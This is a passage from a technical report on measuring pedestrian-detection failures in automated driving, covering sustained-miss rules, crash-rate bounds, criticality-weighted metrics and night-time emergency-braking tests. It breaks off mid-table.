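The researchers trained a detector on JAAD, a public set of driving videos from North America and Eastern Europe. The detector's log-average miss rate was 29.0% for all pedestrians more than 50 pixels high, but it varied widely with the person's height in the image and how much of them was hidden.

| Height in the image | Not hidden | 25–75% hidden | More than 75% hidden |
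|---|---|---|---|
| 50–75 pixels | 46.8% | 54.1% | 62.2% |
| 75–100 pixels | 20.2% | 28.9% | 36.5% |
| 100–200 pixels | 8.0% | 16.1% | 25.7% |
| 200–400 pixels | 7.5% | 13.2% | 19.1% |
| 400–600 pixels | 10.8% | 21.2% | 31.0% |

A detector that meets the one-in-five rule throughout a long video misses a pedestrian in at most 20% of frames. Nine of the 15 groups in the table have a log-average miss rate above 20%. The comparison is rough because this rate combines many confidence thresholds, but it suggests that the detector would often have broken the rule, especially for people who look small because they are far away.

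The 50-metre requirement is about those people, and the test data contained few of them. Gauerhof and colleagues note that most pedestrians in JAAD are very close to the car. With the earlier example's focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall is 34 pixels high at 50 metres, below the smallest group in the table.

In snowy scenes, the miss rates were lower in most groups. For the smallest pedestrians who were not hidden, the rate was 39.3% instead of 46.8%. But the videos showed snow on the ground and none falling, so the lower rates are not evidence that the detector works in a snowstorm.

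Gauerhof and colleagues could not test the one-in-five rule. The JAAD labels track each person from frame to frame, so the data would have allowed a test, but the researchers had no software pipeline to produce the evidence and left this for future work. They also concluded that JAAD failed several of their requirements for training data, because it included no British roads, fog or people with disabilities, for example. They mainly wanted to show how an engineer can trace a requirement for the whole car down to requirements for the data and the network, and the one-in-five rule was one step in that demonstration.

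### The rule in SMIRK

Borg and colleagues adopted the rule for SMIRK two years later and tested it. Under their version, the system may miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in at most one of five consecutive images, and it must meet this limit in 99% of such sequences.

SMIRK's rule is looser than the original in two ways. The camera records ten images per second instead of 30, so the one permitted miss lasts three times as long. The detector may also break the rule in 1% of the windows.

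The table shows how SMIRK performed in the independent verification, first with the detector alone and then with the filter that rejects unfamiliar images.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
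| Five-frame windows with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% (written requirement) or 3% (test report) | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK also had to place pedestrians within 50 centimetres of their true position and process at least ten images per second. The largest position error in the verification was 12.8 centimetres, and the slowest image in the system tests took 52 milliseconds, so it met both requirements easily.

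In the last row of the table, the written requirement allows 1% of windows to break the rule, but the test results use a limit of 3%. The paper does not explain the change. The detector alone passes under either limit. With the filter, which is how SMIRK runs, 2.3% of windows break the rule, so the system meets the 3% limit but fails the 1% limit. The verification concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements.

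On the earlier internal test data, the filter barely changed the share of bad windows, which was 0.21% without it and 0.24% with it. The developers could therefore have expected to pass at 1%. The problem appeared only when independent testers used pedestrian figures that had not been used in development.

The misses were also strongly clustered. The detector alone missed 0.14% of pedestrians within 80 metres. If those misses had been independent, about 0.002% of five-frame windows would have contained two or more of them. The measured share was 0.13%, about 70 times as high. With the filter, the miss rate was 2.0%. If those misses had been independent, 0.37% of windows would have contained two or more, about a sixth of the share the testers measured. All these figures come from simulated images of single pedestrians in clear weather, so the exact ratios may not apply on real roads.

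### What one per cent allows

The rule allows 1% of windows to be bad but does not restrict how they are distributed. A run of L consecutive misses, where L is at least two, produces L + 2 bad five-frame windows. For example, the four-frame miss in sequence B produced six.

Suppose a test consists of one hour of continuous video at ten frames per second, with a pedestrian always in view. It contains 36,000 frames and 35,996 windows, of which 359 may break the rule. A single run of 357 misses would make exactly 359 windows break the rule, so the detector could miss the pedestrian for almost 36 seconds and still pass if no other window did. At 50 km/h, the car would travel about half a kilometre in that time. With the 3% limit from SMIRK's test report, the run could last about 108 seconds.

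No moving car has the same pedestrian ahead of it for that long, but the rule has a similar effect on short encounters. A car at 50 km/h covers 80 metres in 5.8 seconds, so a pedestrian standing at the roadside is within range for about 57 frames, which contain 53 windows. A test with 100 such pedestrians has 5,300 windows, and 1% of them is 53, the same number as for one pedestrian. The detector could therefore satisfy the rule while missing one of the 100 people from the first frame to the last, as long as it found the other 99 every time.

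SMIRK's requirement is therefore a better measure than recall because it is sensitive to clustering, but it shares recall's weakness of averaging over people. The original rule for the crossing avoids this problem by allowing no exceptions.

### Adding a cap on the length of a miss

The obvious fix is to keep the 1% allowance but add a second rule that no run of misses may ever last longer than five frames. A run of five misses spoils seven windows, so the hour of video could contain at most 51 such runs. The longest time between two detections would fall from almost 36 seconds to 0.6 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 8 metres.

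The cap should come from the time budget, which differs for each encounter. If SMIRK starts looking for a pedestrian four seconds before a collision at its top speed of 70 km/h, with the same braking and delay as before, the car has 1.9 seconds, or 18 frames, to spare, so a cap of five frames leaves plenty of margin. But if a pedestrian steps out 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 60 km/h, the car has only five frames to spare, and at 70 km/h it has none. A fixed cap can therefore be unnecessarily strict for a distant pedestrian and too loose for a close one. Setting the cap as a share of the remaining spare time would avoid this but complicate the test.

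The cap also allows a detector to find a pedestrian in only one frame out of six. With the 1% allowance, this could continue for more than half a minute in the hour of video, and a tracker that needs three detections in a row would never confirm the pedestrian during that time. To prevent this, the engineer could limit how long the planner goes without a confirmed track instead of how many frames the detector misses. This tests the detector and tracker together, so the test has to be repeated whenever either changes.

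For people who are in view only briefly, the engineer still needs a separate limit on how many the detector never finds.

Finally, no finite test can show that a long miss never happens. An evaluator who observes 3,000 independent encounters without one can claim, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than one encounter in 1,000 contains one. SMIRK's verification data came from 1,848 scripted scenes with three pedestrian figures. Even if none of them contained a long miss, the limit would be only about one in 600. That limit also assumes the scenes are independent, which they are not, because they reuse the same three figures.

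### Nine misses plus five

The time budget applies to a pedestrian the detector has not found yet. A miss that begins after the car has started braking needs a different calculation. Salay and colleagues worked one out for a stopped car ahead, and *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* takes its example of nine misses and then five more from their calculation.

In one example, an automated car travels at the city speed limit of 40 km/h, and its lidar detector processes ten frames per second. About 35 metres from a stopped vehicle, the car starts braking gently at 2.0 m/s², which would stop it 4 metres short of the vehicle.

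Then the detector begins to miss the stopped vehicle. For nine frames, the tracker coasts and the car keeps braking. After the ninth miss, the tracker drops the vehicle. The car no longer brakes for it and, in the worst case, accelerates at its maximum of 3.0 m/s².

Salay and colleagues used physics and simulation to find the shortest interruption that leads to a crash. It begins 19.65 metres from the stopped vehicle, when the car has slowed to about 7.9 m/s. After accelerating for 0.48 seconds, the car is travelling at 9.4 m/s and has 15.5 metres left, almost exactly the distance it needs to stop with its hardest braking (2.9 m/s² in this example). If the interruption lasts any longer, the car can't avoid the collision. At ten frames per second, 0.48 seconds rounds up to five frames, so the total is 9 + 5 = 14 misses, or 1.4 seconds.

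The result depends heavily on the braking and tracker settings. The car's hardest braking is less than half the 6 m/s² assumed in the time budget. With 6 m/s², the shortest dangerous interruption is 0.84 seconds, or nine frames, and the total rises from 14 to 18 frames. With the original braking, a tracker that drops objects after five misses instead of nine would lower the total from 14 to 10 frames.

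For the same reason, the 14-frame limit does not apply to pedestrians. The braking calculation would be similar for a person standing still in the road, but a pedestrian can start walking during the missed frames, and many trackers treat people differently from vehicles. The example does show that the tracker can account for more of the permitted missed frames than the brakes do.

### From a crash rate to a limit on misses

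Salay and colleagues wanted to connect the detector's error rate with the car's crash rate. They multiply three probabilities for each hazard:

crash rate = exposure × chance of a dangerous series of misses × chance that such a series ends in a crash

The exposure is how often the situation occurs. They assume that the car meets a stopped vehicle at every intersection and that intersections are 500 metres apart. At 40 km/h, the car travels 1.11 metres per frame, so about 0.22% of frames mark the end of such an approach. They set the last factor to 1, a deliberately pessimistic choice that counts every dangerous series as a crash.

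The middle factor depends on the detector. An approach lasts at most 55 frames, and a dangerous series is one with at least 14 misses in those frames, whether or not they are consecutive. If p is the chance of a miss in one frame and the misses are independent, the chance of such a series is the sum of

C(55, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ

for every k from 14 to 55, where C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 55.

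The researchers measured p on KITTI frames that show a vehicle ahead, separately for ordinary scenes and for crowded ones with more than ten objects within 40 metres. They then added a margin for the limited sample size.

| Scenes | Frames tested | Vehicle ahead missed | With 99% confidence margin | Chance of at least 14 misses in 55 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 0.0000115 |
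| Crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 0.00206 |

The detector missed slightly fewer vehicles in the crowded scenes, which make up only about 4% of the data. But with only 67 frames, the margin of error is so wide that these scenes account for almost 90% of the final estimate. More test frames might lower the estimate considerably without any change to the detector.

Together, the three factors give an upper bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per frame. Salay and colleagues don't convert this to a rate per distance, but at 1.11 metres per frame it corresponds to about one crash every 5,000 kilometres, or 320 per million miles. The safety case template they cite has a sample claim of at most 89 crashes of every kind per million miles, so the bound is not yet low enough to support such a claim. The real rate could be much lower because the bound is pessimistic.

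An engineer can reverse the same calculation to derive a limit on the detector's miss rate. Suppose the company accepts at most one crash of this kind per million kilometres. The car approaches a stopped vehicle two million times in that distance, so the chance of a dangerous series can be no higher than one in two million per approach. Solving the formula for p gives a miss rate of about 5.1% per frame. The detector nearly achieved that rate in ordinary scenes, before the margin for error, so the target looks within reach.

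It is achievable only if the misses are independent. Salay and colleagues say this assumption suits typical cars but fails for unusual ones, because a detector that misses an unusual car in one frame will probably miss it in every later frame. They propose a separate formula for unusual cars as future work.

Suppose the same 5.1% per-frame miss rate arises because the detector never finds about one stopped car in 20 and always finds the others. If no other sensor detects those cars, the automated car would hit one roughly every 10 kilometres instead of every million kilometres. To reach the target, the detector could permanently miss no more than one stopped car in two million. For objects of this kind, the engineer has to limit the share that the detector never finds instead of the per-frame miss rate.

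*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* shows how easily an analysis can leave out how long a miss lasts. It takes the nine and the five from Salay and colleagues but applies their method to a camera detector that processes unrelated single images. It then counts every vehicle missed in the area ahead as hazardous, even if the miss lasts only one frame. The resulting bound corresponds to about one crash every 2 kilometres and does not use the 14-frame limit. Without video, the researchers could not have counted 14 misses of the same vehicle.

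### Official tests and standards

Official tests generally measure what the car does, and none of the three described here is known to limit how many frames the detector can miss. The US standard for automatic emergency braking, FMVSS 127, which NHTSA adopted in 2024, requires cars to stop for pedestrian dummies on a test track without touching them, in daylight and in the dark. Euro NCAP, the European consumer testing programme, awards points for avoiding a dummy or slowing down before hitting it. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires the car to avoid a pedestrian who crosses in front of it under defined conditions.

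ISO/PAS 8800, on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, and UL 4600, on safety cases for autonomous products, cover the developer's process and evidence. Under both, the developer chooses and justifies the measurable requirements. A developer could use a limit on sustained misses as a safety performance indicator under UL 4600, but would have to derive the number, for instance from a time budget. The UN has been working on a broader regulation for automated driving systems, built around safety cases and audits. These rules change, so a developer needs to check the versions in force.

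A track test limits the length of a miss indirectly. If a car with the brakes and delay assumed above is travelling at 50 km/h and stops before hitting a dummy that becomes visible at 40 metres, its detector missed the dummy for at most 12 frames at the start. But a car that brakes harder, at 8 m/s², could miss it for 15 frames and still pass. Regulators have good reason to accept this, because better brakes protect a pedestrian just as well as earlier detection, and a test of the whole car also works for end-to-end systems that produce no list of pedestrians.

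Such tests are limited because they include few runs and the dummies look alike. A detector that finds a standard dummy in the first frame will probably do so again in the next run, but it may go the whole approach without detecting a person who looks quite different.

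## Which missed pedestrians matter most?

Recall counts a person missed on a distant pavement the same as a person missed ten metres ahead in the car's path. Criticality measures how dangerous it would be to miss a particular object. Researchers base it on how soon a collision could happen, how hard the car would have to brake or steer to avoid one, or how much the miss changes the car's planned path.

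### Distance and time to collision

Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues (2024), in *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving*, give each pedestrian a weight between 0 and 1. They start from reachable sets. A reachable set contains every position that a person or car could reach within a given time, so it grows as the evaluator looks further ahead. Their time to collision, t, is the earliest moment at which the car's set and the pedestrian's set overlap. A collision could happen then, but it need not. With d for the pedestrian's distance, the formulas are

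time weight = 1 − (t ÷ longest time considered)²

distance weight = 1 − (d ÷ longest distance considered)²

criticality = (2 × time weight + distance weight) ÷ 3

With limits of 4 seconds and 40 metres, a pedestrian who is 10 metres away and could be hit in one second has a criticality of 0.94. For a pedestrian who is 35 metres away and could be hit in 3.5 seconds, the criticality is 0.23.

The distance weight accounts for people close to a slow car. A slow car has a small reachable set, so even someone directly in front of it can have a long time to collision. If the car is creeping towards a person 5 metres away and the time weight is zero, the distance weight still gives that person a criticality of 0.33.

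The researchers divided the pedestrians in the nuScenes validation data into zones to see how detectors perform where it matters. The critical zone contains those within 20 metres and less than 1.7 seconds from a possible collision. It held 159 labelled pedestrians, or 2.1% of the total, so a detector could miss all of them and lose 2.1 percentage points of overall recall. Another 14.8% were within 20 metres but had more time before a possible collision.

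| Detector | Recall, critical | Recall, within 20 m but not critical | Recall, all others |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 88.1% | 79.0% | 44.1% |
| FCOS | 91.8% | 87.9% | 64.9% |

Lyssenko and colleagues then used the criticality weights in training, so that errors on critical pedestrians influenced the network more. Recall in the critical zone rose to 90.6% for RetinaNet and 95.0% for FCOS. Out of 159 labels, that is only four fewer misses for RetinaNet and five fewer for FCOS, and some of the labels may belong to the same person in successive frames. Training with the distance weight alone gave the same recall in this zone but lower precision.

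Volk and colleagues first decide whether a missed object matters at all. They predict the positions of the car and the object for slightly longer than the car needs to brake to a stop. They then compare the gap between them with the safety distances in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for safe driving from 2017. If the gap becomes too small, the miss is critical, and the score for the whole frame is multiplied by a factor that depends on the likely injury:

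- 0.9 for almost no effect
- 0.75 for a risk of minor injury
- 0.5 for a risk of serious injury
- 0 for a high probability of death

The worst miss in the frame determines the factor. In one KITTI scene, researchers increased the speeds to put a cyclist on a collision course. The detector found five of the nine objects and made no false detections, for a recall of 55.6% and a precision of 100%, but it missed the cyclist, so the safety score was zero.

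The safety score can also favour a detector that finds fewer objects. In a simulated motorway scene, the detector YOLOv3 found 23% of objects and another, RRC, found only 4%. RRC still had the higher safety score, 0.19 against 0.14, because it found more of the objects that could have led to a collision.

Another factor lowers the score for slow detection, based on the time between an object entering the critical area and its first detection. A delay of up to 0.1 seconds does not lower the score, and a delay as long as the car's braking time reduces it to zero. For a car that brakes at 6 m/s² from 50 km/h, the braking time is 2.3 seconds. With only one object, a delay of 0.5 seconds then gives a factor of 0.82, and a delay of 1.5 seconds gives 0.37.

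Members of the same research group later dropped this factor. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, argue that detection time and collisions are so closely correlated that a metric should not include both. Their weight for a missed object is its criticality multiplied by the severity of the possible collision. For pedestrians, severity comes from a model fitted to real accidents, in which the probability of death or serious injury is

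P = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ), with z = −2.9893 + 0.0013 × speed² + 0.0286 × age

With speed in km/h, a 40-year-old pedestrian's probability of being killed or seriously injured is 80% at 50 km/h and 34% at 30 km/h. The metric treats any probability below 50% as harmless to the person, which seems hard to justify when about one in three collisions at 30 km/h would kill or seriously injure them.

In a simulated crash at an intersection, the detector missed a vehicle approaching from the left. The object safety score fell from 0.74 in the first frame to 0.04 in the 28th, while the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed between 0.76 and 0.93. The safety score fell because the vehicle was getting closer. The number of frames in which the detector had already missed the vehicle did not affect the score.

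### Eight categories of error

These methods need the position and speed of every object. Feifel and colleagues instead sort the errors in single photographs, using labels that show which pixels belong to which person or object. They divide false positives into three categories and labelled pedestrians into five, so that misses can be counted by category.

| Category | Meaning | Labelled pedestrians in CityPersons validation data |
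|---|---|---|
| Foreground | Clearly visible and at least 190 pixels high | 348 |
| Background | Clearly visible but smaller | 1,269 |
| Environmental occlusion | Hidden mainly by objects such as cars, or cut off by the image edge | 364 |
| Crowd occlusion | Hidden mainly by other people | 438 |
| Ambiguous occlusion | Hidden by both | 130 |
| Scale error | Detection centred on a person but the wrong size | – |
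| Localisation error | Detection near a person but badly placed | – |
| Ghost detection | Detection unrelated to any person | – |

The 190-pixel limit comes from a braking distance. Feifel and colleagues calculate that a car travelling at 30 km/h on a slippery road needs 22 metres to stop, including safety margins, and a person at that distance is about 190 pixels high in these images. At 50 km/h, the same calculation gives 45 metres and about 93 pixels, and many background pedestrians would then count as foreground.

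The researchers trained 44 detectors, 11 with each of four backbones (the part of the network that extracts features from the image). The table shows the mean log-average miss rates, where lower is better. In the last column, only ghost detections count as false positives.

| Backbone | "Reasonable" subset | Foreground | Foreground, ghost detections only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGC-HRNet | 9.1% | 3.8% | 1.6% |
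| MDLA-UP | 10.5% | 4.7% | 2.8% |
| CSP-ResNet | 11.0% | 5.2% | 2.2% |
| FPN-ResNet | 11.6% | 4.5% | 1.9% |

FPN-ResNet ranks last on the usual benchmark but second for foreground pedestrians. MDLA-UP drops from second place to last when only ghost detections count as false positives. The best backbone stays the same, although its lead over FPN-ResNet in the last column is within the margin of error.

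Detectors that found every foreground pedestrian also produced many ghost detections: at least 0.48 per image, or almost five a second at ten frames per second. Seven of the 44 detectors missed a foreground pedestrian even at a confidence threshold of 0.01.

The foreground category also leaves out some of the people in most danger. It includes only clearly visible pedestrians, so someone stepping out from behind a parked van falls under environmental occlusion, however close the car is. A developer who looked only at the foreground score would not know if the detector missed that person.

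### The braking a miss demands

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, express the danger of a miss as the braking needed to avoid a collision. For a pedestrian standing in the car's path, their equations reduce to

required deceleration = v² ÷ [2 × (R − v × reaction time)]

where v is the car's speed and R the distance to the pedestrian. The reaction time is 0.3 seconds. The maximum deceleration rate is the highest value reached in any frame of the miss, capped at 10 m/s².

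Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) towards a pedestrian who comes into view at 30 metres. If the detector finds them at once, the car needs to brake at

13.9² ÷ [2 × (30 − 4.2)] ≈ 3.7 m/s²

If the detector misses them for 1.1 seconds, or about 11 frames at ten frames per second, the car is only 15 metres away and still travelling at the same speed. It now needs

13.9² ÷ [2 × (15 − 4.2)] ≈ 8.9 m/s²

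Halving the distance to the pedestrian more than doubles the braking required, because the car travels the same 4.2 metres before the brakes take effect. The severity labels in the table come from Kaul and colleagues.

| First detected at | Time missed | Braking needed | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 0 s | 3.7 m/s² | Moderate |
| 25 m | 0.4 s | 4.6 m/s² | Critical |
| 20 m | 0.7 s | 6.1 m/s² | Imminent |
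| 15 m | 1.1 s | 8.9 m/s² | Imminent |

In the last row, a car that can brake at only 6 m/s² would hit the pedestrian at about 29 km/h. The result is sensitive to the reaction time. With the half-second delay used earlier for the time budget, the car would need to brake at 4.2 m/s² at 30 metres and at 12 m/s² at 15 metres, and the second figure is above the cap.

Steering may avoid the object more easily than braking, so Kaul and colleagues also calculate the sideways acceleration needed. In one nuScenes scene, a missed vehicle ahead required the maximum braking of 10 m/s², but a gentle lane change at about 0.5 m/s² would have been enough. Their calculation does not account for whether the neighbouring lane is free.

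They tested three detection and tracking systems on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, another public set of driving recordings. Between 65% and 93% of errors fell below the thresholds for a critical error. The threshold for misses is 4 m/s², and 76% to 81% of missed cars fell below it.

Most of the other missed cars were probably harmless too. On nuScenes, roughly 90% of those above the threshold were outside the self-driving car's path, typically more than 20 metres to one side. Only about 2% of all missed cars were both above the threshold and in the path. The study covers cars and trucks but not pedestrians. The share could be quite different for pedestrians, because they stand closer to the road and can step into it.

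The maximum deceleration rate is also a peak value, so the duration of a miss affects it only indirectly. In the worked example, a longer miss raises the peak because the car keeps getting closer. But a detector that misses the pedestrian only in the frame at 15 metres gets the same 8.9 m/s² as one that misses them in every frame from 30 metres to 15. In an Argoverse recording, a system missed a vehicle almost directly ahead for about 16 seconds, but the miss scored 2.4 m/s², partly because both vehicles were slowing down.

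For false positives, the same researchers do add up the effect over time. Their metric, false speed reduction, multiplies the average braking a phantom requires by how long it lasts. One phantom that lasted 24 frames scored 17.5 m/s, while another that required four times as much braking but lasted three frames scored 9.5 m/s.

### The effect on the planned path

Another approach is to run a planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the detector's output, and compare the results. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, call their version planning KL divergence. Their planner is a neural network trained on about 1.2 million vehicle trajectories from nuScenes. It outputs a probability for each position the car might occupy at each future time. For one such time, the score is

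D = sum of P × ln(P ÷ Q) over all positions

where P is the probability of a position given the true objects and Q its probability given the detected ones. The full score adds up D over the planning period, which *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) puts at up to four seconds. A score of zero means the errors did not change the plan.

As a simplified example, suppose the car can either stop or drive on. With a pedestrian in its list of objects, the planner gives stopping a probability of 0.9. If the detector misses the pedestrian, that probability drops to 0.1. Then

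D = 0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.9) ≈ 1.76

For a pedestrian on a distant pavement, the probabilities would hardly change, and D would be close to zero. The evaluator does not have to choose a distance or collision time at which a person starts to matter.

The evaluator has to trust the planner, because the score doesn't penalize missing a pedestrian if the planner would drive on even when the pedestrian is detected. This is a realistic concern, since Apollo failed to handle a pedestrian standing in the road even with perfect perception in the simulations described earlier. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) therefore recommends verifying the planner first and comparing scores only if they come from the same planner.

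Perception zones depend on what the car could do rather than what one planner would do. In *Interaction-Dynamics-Aware Perception Zones for Obstacle Detection Safety Evaluation*, Topan, Leung and colleagues (2022) use Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory that works backwards from a collision to find the combinations of position and speed that could lead to it. The calculation includes how the car and the obstacle can respond to each other. These combinations form a safety zone, and the evaluator counts misses inside it. In their test on nuScenes, the zone captured safety-critical errors better than a simpler baseline.

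### Two safety metrics under injected faults

If these metrics all measured safety well, they should broadly agree. Rønnestad, Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024), in *Validation of Safety Metrics for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, compared planning KL divergence with the object criticality model. This model weights each object by its distance, whether its path crosses the car's, and the time to collision. Its version of recall is

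safety-weighted recall = criticality of detected objects ÷ criticality of all real objects

If one person has a criticality of 0.9 and nine others have 0.05 each, missing only the first gives an ordinary recall of 90% but a safety-weighted recall of 33%.

The researchers ran a lidar detector on randomly selected nuScenes samples, each a single moment in a recording, and considered only cars. They used 894 samples with the original detections. In another 739, they removed up to three correct detections of cars near the test vehicle, and in 923 they added up to three false ones. The table shows the rank correlation between the two metrics, where 1 means they rank the samples identically and 0 means their rankings are unrelated. For the object criticality model, they used a combined score covering both misses and false positives.

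| Detections | All samples | Samples with at most four cars |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Correct detections removed | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| False detections added | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Both metrics got worse on average as the number of injected faults increased, but they often gave conflicting results for individual samples. In one scene, where the test vehicle was turning right at an intersection, the researchers removed the nearest car from the detector's output. Safety-weighted recall fell from 0.998 to 0.720, but planning KL divergence improved slightly, from 3.67 to 3.31, because the planned path moved closer to the correct one.

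Rønnestad and colleagues recommend using both metrics because they provide different information. But the experiment cannot show which measures safety better, because it did not determine whether an error would have caused a crash. It also used separate samples, so it did not test how either metric responds to a sustained miss.

### When a pedestrian changes direction

Any filter that removes "irrelevant" misses has to make assumptions about how people will move. Suppose a man is walking along the pavement, parallel to the road and 2 metres from the path of a car travelling at 50 km/h. If neither changes speed or direction, they will never collide. A filter based on ordinary time to collision therefore discards him, so the detector's score is the same even if it never finds him.

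If he turns and walks towards the road at 1.4 metres per second, he reaches the car's path 1.4 seconds later. The car covers 20 metres in that time. If it was 20 metres away when he turned, they arrive together, and the miss that the filter discarded may be fatal.

Reachability analysis addresses this objection by considering everywhere the man could go. If the reachable sets are large enough to include a sudden turn, he counts as critical while he is still walking along the pavement. The sets depend on assumed limits to how fast people can move and accelerate, but generous limits are more likely to count harmless misses as critical than to leave out dangerous ones.

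If the limits are too generous, however, the filter keeps almost every miss. Kaul and colleagues allow vehicles to accelerate sideways at 2 m/s² for up to five seconds, enough to move 25 metres sideways, and ignore lanes and kerbs. Their filter kept 98% of misses. A stricter filter that follows a single predicted path for each vehicle kept only 2%, but it can discard an object that later changes direction.

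As a compromise, Lyssenko and colleagues restrict the car to its lane and current speed but let pedestrians move more freely. This is reasonable because the system has access to its own car's planned path but can't be sure what a pedestrian will do. The constant-speed assumption can still fail if the car accelerates, which is one reason they report recall separately for people who are nearby but not yet critical.

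Gamerdinger and colleagues also allow for sudden turns by drawing a circle around each pedestrian, with a radius equal to the distance they walk in four seconds. At 1.4 metres per second, that is 5.6 metres. But under the rule as stated, a pedestrian becomes fully critical only when the car is inside the circle. The man in the example would become fully critical about 0.4 seconds before the car drew level with him, far too late for it to stop. The radius is also zero for someone standing still at the kerb.

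A developer can use a strict filter to decide which misses to examine first, but should use a conservative one to decide which misses to ignore. Reporting unweighted recall as well would show how many people the filter left out.

### Which measures add up misses over time

Most of these metrics improve on recall by asking who was missed, but not for how long.

| Measure | What it scores | Does a longer miss count for more? |
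|---|---|---|
| Recall by zone (Lyssenko and colleagues) | Single frames | No, each frame counts separately |
| Foreground miss rate (Feifel and colleagues) | Single images | No |
| Safety score (Volk and colleagues) | Frames, plus the delay before detection | Yes, before the first detection |
| Object safety score (Gamerdinger and colleagues) | Single frames | No |
| Maximum deceleration rate (Kaul and colleagues) | The worst frame of each miss | Only if the danger increases |
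| Planning KL divergence (Philion and colleagues) | The plan at each sampled moment | Only if the planner uses earlier detections |
| Safety-weighted recall (Rønnestad and colleagues) | Single frames | No |

An older measure, time exposed time-to-collision, could help fill this gap. It adds up the time when the time to collision is below a limit, such as two seconds. If an evaluator counts only the frames where the detector misses the pedestrian, the measure shows how long the pedestrian goes undetected while a collision is close. In the braking example, the miss from 30 to 15 metres scores 0.9 seconds and a single missed frame at 15 metres scores 0.1 seconds, although both have the same maximum deceleration rate.

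This total cannot replace the braking measure. Kaul and colleagues calculated both for missed cars and trucks. Of the 3,237 misses that required braking at more than 3 m/s², 42% had a total of zero because the time to collision never fell below two seconds.

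## Which kinds of pedestrian are missed again and again?

A detector that misses a pedestrian because of their clothing, height or posture is likely to keep missing them, since these hardly change in the few seconds a car takes to reach someone. Some people are therefore more likely than others to go undetected for many frames in a row.

Most of the evidence about which pedestrians are repeatedly missed comes from production cars and research detectors. On test tracks, engineers drive a car with automatic emergency braking towards a dummy and record whether the car warns or brakes, but they cannot see the detector's output. Researchers who run detectors on public photographs can count every miss, but single images don't show how long a miss would last. Most robotaxis carry lidar, and nobody is at the wheel to correct an error. Their operators mainly publish crash records, which leave out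 every miss that ended harmlessly. These systems differ in sensors, training data and thresholds, so a weakness in one doesn't prove the same weakness in another.

### Darkness

Hsu, in *Verification and Validation of Machine Learning Applications in Advanced Driving Assistance Systems*, analyses NHTSA-supervised tests of eleven 2020 car models. Each car drove at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy that crossed the road, stood with its back to the car or walked away from it. Hsu counted the dummy as detected when the car gave a forward collision warning. The night tests had no street lighting.

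| Light | Runs with a warning, all cars | Two of the cars | A third car, dummy crossing | The same car, dummy not crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 174 of 190 (92%) | 36 of 37 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 8 |
| Night, high beams | 159 of 191 (83%) | 10 of 30 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 7 |
| Night, low beams | 102 of 152 (67%) | 0 of 22 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 4 |

Cars differed widely in ways the averages don't show. Two warned in nearly every daytime run and in none with low beams. A third warned in every run with a crossing dummy, day and night, but with low beams it never warned about a dummy that was standing or walking away. In daytime, a fourth car gave no warning in six runs with a crossing dummy but warned in all six runs with one that was not crossing.

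If a car gives no warning before hitting a test dummy, it has failed to respond throughout the approach. The most likely reason is a sustained miss. But the detector may also have found the dummy in scattered frames without the tracker ever confirming it, or the system may have detected the dummy and predicted no collision. An observer outside the car can't tell which of these happened.

Warning times give a rough idea of how long a delay lasts. *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), from the American motoring organisation AAA, reports tests of four cars from the 2024 and 2025 model years, with five runs in each condition. A dummy in ordinary clothing crossed at walking pace in front of a car travelling at 40 km/h. By day, the Honda Accord warned an average of 1.6 seconds before the predicted collision. At night, it warned in only three of the five runs, an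 average of 0.8 seconds before. The Chevrolet Malibu's warnings also came about 0.8 seconds later at night than by day, which is about eight frames at ten frames per second, or almost 9 metres of travel. The Toyota Camry and Tesla Model 3 warned at about the same time by day and night.

A collision in such a test does not prove that the detector missed the dummy. The Tesla gave a warning in all five daytime runs but never braked automatically, and it hit the dummy in two of them.

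These results also go out of date quickly. When AAA ran the night test in 2019 with earlier versions of the same four models, the cars hit the dummy in all 16 runs and never gave a warning. The newer cars avoided it in 12 of 20 runs.

Crash records show the same weakness in older cars. In *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, compared cars with and without automatic braking for pedestrians. Cars with the system had a 30% lower rate of pedestrian injury crashes, but the system made no difference at night on roads without streetlights. Crash records cannot show whether the detector, the brakes or something else was at fault.

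### Reflective clothing

Clothing that helps drivers notice a person at night can make a car's software more likely to miss them. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested three 2023 car models in 167 night runs at 40 km/h. An adult dummy crossed the road wearing black clothing, white clothing, black clothing with a reflective jacket, or black clothing with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. They also varied the street lighting up to 20 lux, the level that US guidance recommends for crosswalks.

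The Subaru Forester stopped in time in every run except one. The other two cars hit the dummy in more than 80% of their runs. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives their average speed reductions with low beams:

| Car | Street lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
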